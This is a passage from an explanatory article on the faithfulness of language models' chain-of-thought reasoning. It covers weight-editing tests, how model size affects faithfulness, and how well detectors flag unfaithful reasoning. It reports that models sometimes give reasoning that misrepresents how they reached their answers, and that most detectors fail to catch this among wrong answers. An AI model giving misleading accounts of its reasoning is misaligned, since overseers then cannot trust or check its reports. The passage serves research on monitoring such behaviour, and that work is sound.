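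Outsiders can run a more direct test on open models. Bentham and colleagues suggest finding the parameters that store the facts used in a piece of written reasoning, altering them, and checking whether the answer changes more than it does after random alterations. This requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

Later research hasn't settled how model size affects the faithfulness of reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work that found larger models generally more faithful, contrary to Lanham and colleagues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length before answering are generally more faithful than others, though they still sometimes give misleading reasoning. That comparison is between training methods, so it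 doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The most recent evidence uses human labels that mark individual pieces of reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used these labels to evaluate automatic detectors that use only a model's behaviour. They scored each detector by how often it ranked an unfaithful example above a faithful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Flagging every wrong answer scored 0.696, as good as or better than every purpose-built metric. Only a language model asked to judge the reasoning did better, at 0.782.

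None of the metrics did detectably better than chance among wrong answers, where 69% of the unfaithful reasoning occurred. The language-model judge still scored 0.679 among wrong answers, and 0.830 among correct ones.

Unfaithful reasoning is associated with wrong answers under these labels, but with high accuracy under the corrected measure from Bentham and colleagues. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the first compares individual answers and the second compares models. But human readers could judge a larger, more accurate model to be more faithful while a count of how often its answer stays the same makes it look less faithful.
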